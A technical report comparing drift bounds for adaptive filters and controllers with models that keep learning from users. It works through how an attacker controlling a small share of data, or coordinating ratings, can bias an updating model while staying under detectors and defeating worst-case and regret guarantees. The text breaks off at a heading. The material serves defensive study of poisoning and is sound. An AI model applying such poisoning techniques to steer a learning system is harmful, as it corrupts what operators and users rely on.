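# Can a model that keeps learning from its users be bounded against deliberate drift, as an adaptive filter is bounded against system change?

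## Adaptive filters, models that keep learning, and what a bound on drift means

An adaptive filter is an algorithm that estimates a system's parameters from a stream of measurements, correcting the estimate after each one. Engineers use these filters to cancel echo and noise, equalise communication channels and control machines in real time. Over some fifty years, they have worked out how far the estimate can be from the true values when the system changes. Some AI models now keep learning after deployment, from their users' ratings, corrections and messages. They update their parameters by much the same rule, so the same theory might limit how far those parameters can move, but a difficulty is that some users may be deliberately pushing them in one direction.

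### The update rule

During a hands-free phone call, the other person's voice comes out of a loudspeaker, bounces around the room and enters the microphone. Without an echo canceller, that person would hear their own words come back. The canceller estimates how the room turns loudspeaker sound into microphone sound, predicts the echo and subtracts it. *Neural Kalman Filters for Acoustic Echo Cancellation* (Seidel, Enzner and colleagues, 2025) represents the estimate as a list of numbers, one for each delay, giving the strength of the sound that arrives after that delay. These numbers are the filter's parameters, and their correct values change when people in the room move.

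The best-known way to correct them is the least mean squares algorithm (LMS), which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × error × input

In symbols, the update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) + μ·e(t)·x(t), where x is the recent loudspeaker signal and e is the microphone signal minus the echo predicted with the old parameters. The step size μ is a small positive number that sets how far one sample moves the parameters. The slope of the squared error with respect to the parameters is −2·e·x, so a small move along e·x reduces the error on that sample.

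Suppose the room needs only one parameter, an echo strength whose true value is 0.5, and the current estimate is 0.3. The loudspeaker plays a sample of size 2. The microphone picks up 1.0, the prediction was 0.6, and the error is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1 the correction is 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08, and the estimate rises to 0.38. Now let the person in the room speak at the same instant and add 1.6 to the microphone signal. The error becomes 2.0, the correction 0.4, and the estimate lands on 0.7, well past the truth. (A small step size shrinks every correction but does not cap it. Double the error and the parameters move twice as far.)

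Seidel and colleagues explain that a larger error may come from a change in the room, which calls for a larger step size, or from speech at the near end, which calls for a smaller one. The error alone doesn't show which has happened. According to Valin (2016), in *On Adjusting the Learning Rate in Frequency Domain Echo Cancellation With Double-Talk*, most echo cancellers try to detect when both people are talking and freeze the filter during that time. Valin's method instead adjusts the step size to the estimated interference. Both methods rely on the assumption that nobody times their speech to mislead the filter.

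The same structure covers a family of algorithms. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) write it with an "adaptation gain" in place of the step size, which can be a matrix so that different parameters change at different speeds. They also point out that the structure has memory, since the parameters stay where they are when the error is zero. A wrong correction also stays until later data undo it, and the data can do that only if they carry information about the affected parameter, a property engineers call excitation. When the loudspeaker is silent, the input is zero and the parameters don't update, whatever the microphone picks up. A far-end voice with little high-frequency sound barely changes the high-frequency part of the estimate, and that part can be badly wrong without anyone hearing an echo.

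### Why a filter has to forget

A filter for a system that never changes can weigh all its data equally. Recursive least squares does this by computing, after each sample, the parameters that best fit everything measured so far. Its gain shrinks as data accumulate. With one parameter, a constant input of 1 and a starting gain of 1, the gain runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the 999th sample moves the estimate by a thousandth of the error. Zhang (2022) notes in *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* that the algorithm eventually stops updating. This is fine for a constant system, but it makes the algorithm useless for tracking one that keeps changing, such as a room with people moving in it.

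The usual fix is a forgetting factor λ, a number just below 1 that multiplies the weight of old data at each step. Landau and colleagues give typical values of 0.95 to 0.99, which correspond to a memory length, n = 1/(1−λ), of 20 to 100 samples. A shorter memory lets the filter follow changes faster but makes its estimates noisier. LMS also discounts old data, because its step size never shrinks.

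Forgetting gives a great deal of influence to whoever supplies the recent data. At λ = 0.99, the latest 100 samples carry about 63% of the total weight however long the filter has been running, compared with 0.01% in a filter that weights a million samples equally. This is unavoidable within the update rule, because a filter can follow a real change only if recent data can move it.

### Models that learn from their users

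*Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed, 2020) treats adaptive filters and online learning algorithms as cases of one recursion, which computes new parameters from the old ones and the newest data. LMS is one case, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is another. In stochastic gradient descent, each example moves the parameters a small step down the slope of a loss. *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity* (Jin, Zheng and Guo, 2026) points out that LMS and stochastic gradient descent are the same algorithm for a linear model with a squared loss.

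For a neural network, the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter replaces the input in the rule. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, in *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, write the network's update as step size × error × this derivative. In a linear filter, the derivative is the input. Losses other than the squared error change the error term, but each example still contributes a direction and a size to the update.

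*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses an even more general form for models that learn from possibly untrustworthy users: θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t)), where z is the newest datapoint and F is any update rule. Without its regularising term, the paper's introductory example is a running average, θ(t+1) = (1−η)·θ(t) + η·z(t), where η is the step size. This is exponential forgetting with λ = 1−η.

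In the phone, the tracking error is the gap between the filter's estimate and the room's actual echo path. A chat model has no equivalent of that path, because the data from its users largely define what counts as a good answer. Measuring its drift therefore requires first choosing a reference, such as the parameters at release or the parameters that honest data alone would have produced.

The time index t can also stand for different intervals. An echo canceller updates per sample or short block of samples, thousands of times in a call. Some models update per session, adapting to one user's inputs while in use and returning to their starting parameters afterwards. This confines any damage to the session as long as nothing is carried over. Others update per release, when the operator trains on a batch of data collected from many users and puts out a new version. Here t counts versions and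 z is a whole dataset. The recursion is the same, but the operator can inspect the data and the new parameters between steps.

In this report, "drift" means a movement of the learner's own parameters or behaviour away from the chosen reference. Many authors instead use the word for a change in the system that the filter follows, such as the room. Here, that is system change, or unmodelled change where the filter's model does not describe it. Drift can happen without anyone intending it. Poisoning is the deliberate version, in which someone supplies data to change what a model learns. The displacement is how far an attack has moved the parameters in the direction the attacker wants.

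The attacker's share, ν, is the fraction of incoming data that the attacker controls. Bose and colleagues assume that at each step the learner receives a datapoint of the attacker's choosing with probability ν, and otherwise one from honest users. They also restrict the attacker to a set of permitted datapoints, which can represent input checks or the need to avoid an outlier detector. The running average shows why both limits matter. If honest data average 0 and an attacker with a 5% share always sends the value 10, the estimate settles around 0.5. If the learner accepts values up to 1,000, an attacker with the same share can move the estimate to around 50. Because ν measures the share of data rather than of people, one busy account can have a larger share than a thousand quiet ones.

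### Four claims that go by the name of a bound

Projection moves a model's parameters back into an allowed set whenever they leave it, which bounds the parameters whatever the data are. The bound's usefulness depends on what the model can do within that set, and a large network may behave very differently after only a small change in its parameters.

Much of the classical literature bounds the average error instead. For example, *Mean-square Analysis of the NLMS Algorithm* (Al-Naffouri, Moinuddin and Ali, 2021) derives the mean squared error of a version of LMS that divides each correction by the energy of the input. Its formulas assume the statistics of the noise, the input and the system change are known, and average over all three. The average error can be small even if rare errors are large, and the formulas stop applying once someone supplies data with different statistics.

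A worst-case bound holds for every disturbance within stated limits. Hassibi and colleagues provide the classical example, without any assumptions about the noise. For a system with fixed parameters and a small enough step size, the summed squared prediction error of LMS never exceeds the summed squared disturbance plus a term for the error in the initial guess. This bound holds even if an attacker chooses the disturbance while observing the filter. But the bound grows with the disturbance, so an attacker who can create a large disturbance may cause a large error. For neural networks, the guarantee holds only locally, with a good initial guess and small disturbances.

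People outside engineering usually care about a model's behaviour, meaning what it outputs. A large change in the parameters can leave behaviour almost the same, and a small change can alter it a lot. Jin and colleagues need excitation to bound the error in the parameters, but not to bound the accumulated prediction error. Similarly, the phone can cancel an echo well with some of its parameters wrong. Bose and colleagues bound behaviour under attack by computing a certificate, an upper limit on the harm that any attacker within stated constraints can do. That harm may be the model's prediction error on data that the attacker cares about.

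That certificate limits the average harm per step over the long run, even under the worst-case attacker. A model could satisfy it and still behave very badly for a few hours. Calling a model "bounded" therefore means little without specifying which quantity the bound limits, what it averages over and which disturbances it allows.

### Disturbances that react

A phone and a chat model differ most in the admitted disturbances. Al-Naffouri and colleagues assume that the noise, the inputs and the system change are independent of one another, and call this "well justified in real practice". The assumption is mostly justified for a phone, because the person in the room doesn't know the filter's current estimate and doesn't time a cough by it. For the sharper of their two tracking bounds, Vlaski and colleagues similarly assume that the change in the system averages zero and does not depend on the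 filter's current error.

Research on online learning distinguishes oblivious adversaries, which ignore the learner's actions, from adaptive ones, which can react to them. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives the weather as an example of the first and competitors in a stock market as an example of the second. The distinction affects how to interpret regret, the gap between the learner's total result and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The calculation assumes the adversary would have made the same moves against that fixed choice. An adaptive adversary would have moved differently, so the comparison describes something that could not have happened.

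The assumption of indifference matters because coordinated disturbances can move a parameter much further than random ones. Suppose 100 disturbances each push a parameter by 0.01, and ignore the pull of honest data. If the signs are random, the pushes mostly cancel and the net movement is typically about 0.1, but if someone makes all the signs the same, it is 1.0. In general, the random sum grows with the square root of the number of pushes, while the coordinated sum grows in proportion to the number. Jin and colleagues include the square-root property in their definition of well-behaved random disturbances. Under that definition, a smaller step size reduces the effect of noise on their error bound. When they assume only that the disturbances are bounded in size, the noise term no longer shrinks with the step size. Even this more cautious bound requires inputs with enough excitation, and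 in a model that learns from users, the users supply the inputs.

An attacker can push a model in one direction without observing it, by sending the same datapoint indefinitely. An attacker who watches the model can also look for the datapoint that moves the current parameters furthest, stay just below a detector's threshold, and change tactics when a defence starts to work. Bose and colleagues call this attacker dynamic, in contrast to a static one who corrupts a dataset once before training begins. They assume the dynamic attacker sees the whole history of the parameters. They concede that this may be too much access, but someone with enough side knowledge can infer hidden parameters from a model's answers.

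How often an attacker can react depends on how often the model updates. If it updates after every sample, the attacker can choose each datapoint after seeing the effect of the previous one. If it updates only when the operator releases a new version, the attacker has to choose a whole batch of data before seeing the effect of any of it.

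## A filter with exponential forgetting that tracks a changing system

The tracking error of a forgetting filter has an exact formula when a single parameter wanders at random and the filter measures it through random noise. The same trade-off appears, with different constants, in filters with many parameters and in bounds that assume nothing about randomness.

### One parameter on a random walk

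Let θ*(t) be the true parameter at step t. It follows a random walk: at every step it moves by a random amount w(t), which averages zero, has variance q and is independent of everything before it. The filter receives a measurement y(t) = θ*(t) + v(t), where the noise v(t) averages zero and has variance r. It then updates its estimate by exponential forgetting:

θ(t) = λ·θ(t−1) + (1−λ)·y(t)

Call the gap between estimate and truth d(t) = θ(t) − θ*(t). Substituting the measurement into the update gives

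d(t) = λ·[d(t−1) − w(t)] + (1−λ)·v(t)

The old gap, the new movement and the new noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the filter has settled, the average squared gap P is the same before and after an update. That means P = λ²(P + q) + (1−λ)²r, and solving for P gives

P = [λ²q + (1−λ)²r] / (1−λ²)

The part containing q is the lag. Old measurements reflect earlier values of the parameter, and a long memory gives them more weight. The part containing r is the noise that the filter does not average out, and it is larger when the memory is short. For λ close to 1, the lag part is about q/[2(1−λ)] and the noise part is about (1−λ)r/2. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at 1−λ ≈ √(q/r), where the squared error is about √(qr).

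If r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the noise is typically of size 1 and the parameter moves by about 0.01 per step. The best 1−λ is then about 0.01, which gives the filter a memory of about 100 samples. The squared error is about 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.1, a tenth of the noise in a single measurement.

| λ | Memory length | Lag part | Noise part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
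| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0526 | 0.0531 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.0024 | 0.0101 | 0.0125 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.0099 | 0.0025 | 0.0124 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0499 | 0.0005 | 0.0504 |

Halving or doubling the memory from its best value raises the squared error by about 25%, but a memory ten times too long or too short makes the error five times as large. If the noise and the movements are Gaussian, the filter with the best λ is the steady-state Kalman filter for this system, and no other estimator has a smaller average squared error.

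All of this depends on q and r being right. If the parameter starts moving ten times as far per step, q rises to 0.01 and the lag part at λ = 0.99 goes from 0.005 to 0.49. A filter retuned to λ ≈ 0.9 would have a squared error of about 0.1. (Filters that retune or reset themselves are the subject of a later section.)

The direction of the movement matters even more than its size. Suppose the parameter still moves by 0.01 at every step, but always upwards. The lag given by the formula for d(t) then settles at λ × 0.01/(1−λ) = 0.99. Its square is about 0.98, some 200 times the squared lag for the random walk. Vlaski and colleagues therefore give a separate bound for movement that does not average to zero. Jin and colleagues draw the same distinction between their two main tracking bounds. As the step size μ shrinks, the lag term in the error grows like 1/√μ if the movements mostly cancel, and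 like 1/μ if they are only limited in size.

### Many parameters: LMS and RLS

In LMS, the step size μ corresponds to 1−λ. Suppose M parameters wander independently, each with variance q, and have uncorrelated inputs of power 1. For small steps, the total squared error is about M·[q/(2μ) + μr/2], so the best step size is again √(q/r). For ten parameters with the example's q and r, the total squared error is then about 0.1. Recursive least squares (RLS) with the same value of 1−λ does equally well on such inputs.

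*Reconfigurable Structures for Direct Equalisation in Mobile Receivers* (2014) gives a formula of this form for RLS in a phone, where the filter undoes the distortion of the radio channel. The noise part is proportional to 1−λ and to the number of filter parameters, and the lag part is proportional to 1/(1−λ) and to the length of the channel. The best λ changes over time because the channel does.

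LMS and RLS behave differently when the inputs excite some parameters more than others. *Combinations of Adaptive Filters* (2021) tabulates the steady error of both under a random walk, together with the best step size and forgetting factor. The error in question is the excess prediction error, the part of the squared prediction error that comes from having the wrong parameters. In the usual small-step approximation it is

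LMS: ½·[μ·r·Tr(R) + Tr(Q)/μ]

RLS: ½·[(1−λ)·r·M + Tr(QR)/(1−λ)]

R is the covariance matrix of the inputs, Q is the covariance matrix of the parameters' changes, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With the best settings, the errors are √(r·Tr(R)·Tr(Q)) for LMS and √(r·M·Tr(QR)) for RLS.

Suppose one parameter has an input of power 1, another has an input of power 0.01, and r = 1. If only the well-excited parameter moves, with q = 0.0001, the best LMS error is 0.010 and the best RLS error is 0.014. If only the weakly excited parameter moves, the LMS error is still 0.010, but the RLS error falls to 0.0014. RLS does better in the second case because it corrects for the weak input, a correction that is wasted when the weakly excited parameter stays still.

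LMS's estimate of the weakly excited parameter is also much worse than the prediction error suggests. In the second case, the estimate's squared error is about 0.5, fifty times the excess prediction error, because the weak input reduces the effect of a parameter error on the prediction. This is why Vlaski and colleagues' bound on the LMS parameter error includes the smallest eigenvalue of R, which is the input power in the least excited direction.

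RLS does not always perform best in practice, either. Jin and colleagues used several filters to remove airport noise from 30 recorded utterances. At the noisiest of the three levels in their main comparison, LMS improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 7.9 decibels and RLS improved it by 3.9. However, they ran RLS only at λ = 0.999, which gives a memory of 1,000 samples, and that may have been too long for speech.

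### Smooth changes and guaranteed stability

A random walk is jagged, but many real systems change smoothly. For example, the strength of each radio path to a phone rises and falls smoothly as its owner walks down a street. Zakharov and Shen (2026) analyse RLS for such channels in *Tracking performance of RLS algorithms in WSSUS channels*. In a WSSUS ("wide-sense stationary uncorrelated scattering") channel, the paths vary independently at random with constant statistics, and a spectrum describes how fast they vary.

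The noise part of the error relative to the channel's power is (1−λ)/(1+λ) × L/SNR, where L is the number of paths and SNR the signal-to-noise ratio. This is the noise part of the one-parameter formula multiplied by the number of paths. For a smooth channel, the leading term of the lag part is proportional to 1/(1−λ)², so doubling the memory quadruples it, whereas for a random walk it would only double. This is because a smooth path keeps going the same way for a while, much like the parameter that always moved upwards. For a jagged channel, the lag part of the formula is still roughly proportional to the memory length.

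For a smooth channel, the forgetting factor λ that minimises the sum has 1−λ proportional to the two-thirds power of the speed of change, rather than to the speed itself, as for the random walk. An engineer who tunes λ with the random-walk rule can therefore get it wrong for a smooth system even after measuring the speed correctly.

Zakharov and Shen also include an error that earlier analyses of standard RLS left out. The filter fits a single set of values to its whole memory, but the channel changes within that memory, and the mismatch acts as extra noise. This effect is small for standard RLS. It becomes the main error when the filter uses its current data to estimate where the channel was about one memory length ago. That estimate can be much more accurate than an estimate of the channel's current state, because the delay removes most of the lag. By their formulas, with ten paths, λ =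 0.99 and a maximum frequency of variation of 0.0001 cycles per sample, the delay cuts the error, excluding noise, about fortyfold.

In simulations without added noise, the predicted error for standard RLS was within 0.06 decibels, or about 1.4%, of the measured error at λ = 0.95 and closer at 0.9875. For late estimates, the prediction was off by up to 2.3 decibels. The largest gap occurred in the fastest-changing channel with the longest memory, when the filter's effective window of about 320 samples was no longer small compared with the roughly 1,000 samples over which the channel stays similar. The derivation treats the paths separately and replaces a varying noise level with its average, and Zakharov and Shen say both steps still need justifying. It also assumes the noise is independent of both the channel and the input.

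*OpenTwin* (2026) uses RLS to keep a simulated copy of a radio network in line with the real one. Its theorem again makes the best 1−λ proportional to the ratio of drift to noise, and the resulting error bound proportional to their product. *OpenTwin* calls this bound a tracking floor but warns that it is the smallest error the analysis can certify, and that the actual error may be lower.

These results describe average errors. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, instead bound the error for every sequence of movements and noise that stays within fixed sizes. RLS keeps a matrix of accumulated information, the inverse of its gain matrix, and each sample adds to it. Lai and Bernstein represent any kind of forgetting as a subtraction from this matrix. Exponential forgetting subtracts a fraction 1−λ of it at every step, and nine other published variants,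 including some with resets, fit the same scheme.

Their strongest guarantee requires that forgetting never adds information, that the gain stays between two positive limits, and that the inputs are bounded and excite every direction in each window of a fixed number of steps. If the true parameters are constant and there is no noise, the error shrinks to zero exponentially. If the parameter changes and the noise are both bounded, the error eventually stays within a radius that depends on those bounds.

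A filter with exponential forgetting needs an upper limit on its gain, because the gain grows when the input carries no information. With one parameter, a constant input of 1 and λ = 0.99, the accumulated information settles at 100 and each sample moves the estimate by 1% of the error. If the input is then zero for 500 samples, the filter keeps discounting old information without gaining any, and the total falls to 0.66. The next sample with an input of 1 moves the estimate by about 60% of the error. Anyone who can choose when the input resumes and what data follow therefore has far more influence over the estimate than the forgetting factor suggests.

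Lai and Bernstein's general bound is loose. In the one-parameter example, if the parameter moves by at most 0.01 per step and the noise is at most 1, the worst possible error is 1.99, with 0.99 from lag and 1 from noise. This happens when both always push the estimate in the same direction. Their formula gives about 40 for the same case because it has to cover every variant and any number of parameters. Even the exact worst case is about twenty times the root-mean-square error under random noise, which is 0.1.

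The theorem also takes the limits on movement and noise as inputs. Lai and Bernstein suggest estimating them from data. This is reasonable for a radio channel, which will probably behave next week as it did last week, but past data contain little information about an attacker who has not started yet.

### The H-infinity bound

Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath proved in *H∞ optimality of the LMS algorithm* (1996) that LMS exactly minimizes the H∞ norm among filters that must predict each output before measuring it. A filter's H∞ norm (read "H-infinity") is the largest possible ratio of the energy of its errors to the energy of the disturbances, where energy means the sum of squares. Engineers had long regarded LMS as a rough approximation to least squares.

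The proof that LMS meets the bound takes a few lines. Let g be the vector of differences between the true parameters, which are constant, and the estimates. The prediction error apart from noise is a = x·g, where x is the input, and v is the disturbance. LMS changes g to g − μ(a+v)x, so the new squared length of g is

|g|² − 2μ·a·(a+v) + μ²·|x|²·(a+v)²

If μ·|x|² is at most 1, the last term is at most μ(a+v)², and the whole expression is at most |g|² + μ(v² − a²). Adding this up over all steps gives

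sum of a² ≤ |g(0)|²/μ + sum of v²

where g(0) is the error of the initial guess. No step of the argument uses any property of v, but inputs with more energy require smaller steps.

No filter can guarantee a ratio below one. Hassibi and colleagues show this with a disturbance that makes every measurement agree with a wrong initial guess. The filter's prediction error is then zero, so its estimate doesn't change, and its true error at each step is as large as the disturbance. RLS doesn't achieve even a ratio of one. In an example where the input was randomly +1 or −1, the worst-case ratio for RLS grew with the number of observations, while for LMS it stayed at one. The worst disturbance for RLS opposed the true output early on and then died away. Early samples change plain RLS's estimate a lot, and its shrinking gain makes it slow to recover.

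The theorem covers disturbances with finite total energy, which must eventually fade. The total error is then finite too, so the prediction error also fades. Ordinary measurement noise never fades. With r = 1, a million samples of noise have a total energy of about a million, and the bound allows an average squared error of about 1 per sample, as large as the noise itself. With constant parameters and μ = 0.01, the actual average squared error under random noise is about 0.005. The bound is about 200 times larger because it must also hold for disturbances that all push the estimate in the same direction.

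An attacker can cause this by adding the same offset to every measurement. The estimate then settles that far from the truth, and the error at each step has the same energy as the offset. The inequality still holds. It also limits how far the parameters can move, since |g|² can grow by at most μ·v² per step, but this limit keeps rising as long as the disturbance continues.

The bound loosens even faster when the system moves. The theorem compares the filter with one fixed set of parameters, so any movement away from that set counts as a disturbance. For a random walk, the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time, and the sum of these squared distances grows with the square of time. With q = 0.0001, this movement alone makes the bound allow an average squared error of about 50 per step after a million steps, whereas the forgetting filter's actual error is 0.01.

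### Regret against a moving target

In online learning, dynamic regret accounts for a changing system by comparing the learner with a sequence of choices that may change at each step, rather than with the best fixed choice in hindsight. The bounds then depend on the path length V, the total distance between consecutive choices in that sequence.

*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) illustrates how a learner that never forgets can do very badly by this measure. Suppose the target is −1 for the first half of the time and +1 for the second half. An average of all past data is close to −1 at the change and reaches 0 only at the end. The regret therefore grows in proportion to the total time T, even though the target moves only once.

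Yuan and Lamperski (2019), in *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond*, prove a bound on the regret of RLS with a forgetting factor and of a wider class of similar algorithms. Apart from smaller terms, the regret is at most a constant times T·(1−λ) plus a constant times V/(1−λ). This bound is lowest when 1−λ is proportional to √(V/T), and the regret is then at most of order √(TV), or log T if the target hardly moves. When each measurement is a noisy reading of the parameter itself, their algorithm matches the exponential average in the example after the first few steps.

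The trade-off between lag and noise thus holds without any assumption about randomness. A short memory adds loss at every step, while a long one adds loss whenever the target moves. The loss functions can be arbitrary, even adversarial, as long as they curve enough and the parameters and gradients stay within fixed limits.

Jacobsen and Cutkosky remove those limits for linear regression. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of T times the target's variability, which they measure by how much each change in the comparison sequence raises the loss on recent data. The algorithm can learn its discount factor while it runs. They also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

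An experiment in *Predictive Linear Online Tracking for Unknown Targets* (2024) agrees with the theory. A controller had to follow a target on a spiral path whose length grew like √T. The formula √(V/T) gives a best 1−λ proportional to T^(−1/4), and this setting had the lowest regret for every run length. The controller without forgetting had the highest regret, and one with λ = 0.3 forgot too quickly to learn how the target moved.

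These bounds guarantee vanishing average regret only if V grows more slowly than T, a condition that fails when the target never stops moving. In the random-walk example, V is about 0.008·T, so the bound on total regret is proportional to T and the bound on average regret per step does not shrink. This agrees with the exact formula, where the squared error stays at 0.01. Unlike the H-infinity bound with its fixed reference, the dynamic bound does not get worse as the run gets longer.

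### A fixed offset in a small share of the data

In the single-parameter case, disturbances no longer average zero if an attacker controls a randomly chosen share ν of the samples and adds an offset B to each. The average measurement is then θ* + νB. The estimate is a weighted average of past measurements, and the weights (1−λ), (1−λ)λ, (1−λ)λ² and so on add up to 1. The attack therefore biases the estimate by νB at every value of λ below 1.

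With ν = 0.05 and B = 4, the bias is 0.2, twice the root-mean-square tracking error of 0.1. The forgetting factor affects only how quickly the estimate reaches this bias. At λ = 0.99, the estimate shifts by 63% of the bias in 100 samples, about five of which come from the attacker. A longer memory equally slows this shift and the recovery after the attack ends.

Because only some samples carry the offset, the attack also looks like extra noise. It raises the effective r from 1 to 1.76, and the total squared error rises from 0.010 to 0.054, of which 0.040 is squared bias. An operator who notices the higher noise and applies the rule 1−λ ≈ √(q/r) will lengthen the memory from about 100 samples to about 130. This lowers the error only to 0.053, because tuning can reduce only the random part and most of the error is now bias.

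The worst-case results all hold here. The H-infinity bound allows for the added energy, and changing the step size cannot shrink the disturbance term in Jin and colleagues' cautious bound. Low regret is no reassurance either, because regret is measured on the data that arrive, including the attacker's. For squared losses, the constant that best fits a mixture of honest and shifted samples is their average, which is displaced by νB. A filter can track that average perfectly and still be 0.2 away from the truth.

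The size of the bias depends on the product of ν and B, so 10% of the samples with an offset of 2 do the same damage as 5% with an offset of 4, and are harder to tell from noise of size 1. A limit on either factor has to come from outside the filter, for example from a check on incoming values or a cap on how much data each person can supply. (An attacker who re-aims at the estimate as it moves appears in the case of the intrusion detector.)

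With several parameters, an offset does lasting damage only if it is correlated with the input. In an echo canceller, a hum unrelated to the loudspeaker signal adds noise but does not shift the parameters on average. To shift an echo strength by 0.2, someone would have to replay the loudspeaker's sound into the microphone, with the right delay and at four times its strength, 5% of the time. A user of a chat model can create such a correlation much more easily, because the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, and can give the same skewed rating whenever a chosen subject comes up.

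## Adaptive controllers whose parameters drifted under small disturbances

An adaptive controller steers a machine or process, which engineers call the plant, and corrects its own parameters as it runs. Its actions affect the measurements it learns from, so a wrong parameter can change the data needed to correct it. A fixed disturbance can make a parameter in such a controller grow forever, whereas a fixed offset in a few measurements biases a forgetting filter by a fixed amount.

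### Proofs without disturbances

According to *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (Miller, 2017), the first general proofs that adaptive controllers could work came around 1980. These proofs covered deterministic systems, with no outside disturbance, as *Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II* (Narendra and Peterson, 1981) points out.

The proofs also relied on detailed knowledge of the plant. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) lists two assumptions. The designer had to know an upper limit on the plant's order, which is roughly the number of separate lags in its response, and its exact relative degree, which describes how gradually the output starts to react to a command. Real plants always have some fast dynamics that the model leaves out, so the second assumption is never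 quite true. Lavretsky, Annaswamy and Gibson date the milestone for stability to 1980 and the milestone for robustness to bounded disturbances to 1986.

### One parameter and a constant disturbance

Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, study a plant with one unknown parameter. In its simplest form it is

dx/dt = θ·x + u + d

where x is the deviation from the desired value of zero, θ is the unknown parameter, u is the controller's command and d is the disturbance. The controller uses an estimate θ̂ to cancel the unknown term, and adds a fixed gain c:

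u = −c·x − θ̂·x

dθ̂/dt = μ·x²

Here μ is the adaptation gain, which does the job of a step size. The stability proof tracks the quantity V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2μ), which combines the deviation and the parameter error. Substituting the equations gives

dV/dt = −c·x² + x·d

Without a disturbance, V cannot increase, so neither error can grow without limit. With a disturbance, the proof fails because V can increase whenever x is smaller than d/c, which is when the controller seems to be doing well.

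Now let d be a small constant ε. The estimate can only rise, because x² is never negative. It could stop rising only if x stayed at zero, but the disturbance pushes the plant away from zero. Sanei and French prove that if the deviation goes to zero, the estimate must go to infinity, and the same holds for a class of nonlinear plants.

Once the estimate θ̂ is well above θ, the deviation is about ε/(θ̂ + c − θ), and θ̂ grows slowly, roughly as the cube root of 3με²t. With θ, c and μ all equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the estimate is about 3 after 1,000 seconds and 31 after a million, although the correct value is 1. Between those times, the deviation falls from about 0.03 to 0.003, so someone watching only the output would think the controller was steadily improving.

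If the disturbance flips from +ε to −ε, the command starts changing at a rate of 2ε(c + θ̂). This rate is 0.8 per second if the flip comes after 1,000 seconds, and 6.4 per second if it comes after a million. Sanei and French use a similar flip to prove that the command's rate of change has no finite limit. An attacker could exploit this with disturbances no larger than 0.1.

Narendra and Peterson found the same pattern when they simulated a second-order plant with a sine-wave disturbance of amplitude 4. When there was no command to follow, the output error tended to zero while the parameter error grew without bound. When the command varied enough, all the signals and parameters stayed bounded.

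### The Rohrs counterexample

In the one-parameter plant, a high gain is harmless as long as the disturbance stays constant. Rohrs and colleagues showed what happens when the plant has dynamics that the model leaves out. Their controller treated the plant as first-order, with the transfer function 2/(s+1), a standard description of how a system responds at each frequency. The simulated plant had an additional fast, well-damped part, 229/(s²+30s+229). The controller's command was

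u = k_y·y + k_r·r

where y is the measured output and r is the value it should reach. Each parameter changed at a rate proportional to the output error times the signal that it multiplied.

The starting values, k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, gave a stable loop. Rohrs and colleagues set a constant target output of 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5·sin(8t) to the output. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but k_y drifted for several hundred seconds until the controller became unstable. By the standard stability test, with the other values held fixed, the loop for this plant becomes unstable at k_y ≈ −17. A first-order plant would be stable for every negative k_y, so the instability could not be predicted from the first-order model.

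The parameter k_y drifts because the disturbance appears twice in its update, once in the error and once in the measured output. Their product contains the square of a sine wave, which averages more than zero. A disturbance that averages zero therefore pushes k_y in one direction. The push is proportional to the square of the disturbance, and Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to that square. Halving the part of the disturbance that reaches the output makes instability take four times as long to develop, but doesn't stop the drift.

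A smaller disturbance isn't necessarily safer on a different plant. Rohrs and colleagues repeated the simulation with less well-damped fast dynamics and a disturbance of only 0.1·sin(8t). The parameters drifted more slowly, but this plant becomes unstable after less drift, at k_y ≈ −4.4, so instability took about as long to appear as before.

### Directions without excitation

In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of values produced the right steady output, and disturbances could move the parameters along the curve formed by these pairs. Åström recommended checking the excitation and, when it is too low, either adding a test signal or switching off adaptation.

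Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, give a simpler example. Suppose a model predicts the next output as h·y + b·u, where y is the current output and u is the input. If the input is always 1, the output settles at b/(1−h). The true values are h = −0.7 and b = 0.7, which give an output of 0.41. But h = 0 and b = 0.41 give the same output, as does every other point on the straight line through these two points. In their simulation, the estimates quickly reached the line and then drifted along it.

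In an echo canceller, a direction with no input gets no updates. But the model in Hovd and Bitmead's example uses its own past outputs as inputs, and those outputs contain noise. The noise keeps the updates going in a direction where the data carry almost no information, so almost nothing pulls the parameters back.

An input that is varied enough prevents the drift. Hovd and Bitmead cite the standard rule that an input made of m sine waves of different frequencies can determine 2m parameters. They also simulated a controller with five unknown parameters and a command made of two sine waves, which can determine only four. The estimates drifted over two million samples, while control performance looked much the same as without drift.

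Rohrs and colleagues add that the input has to vary at the right frequencies. In another of their simulations, the command itself contained a large sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, where the neglected dynamics matter most. This command was exciting enough by the usual measure, but the data were informative about behaviour that the model could not represent, and the system became unstable.

### Bursting

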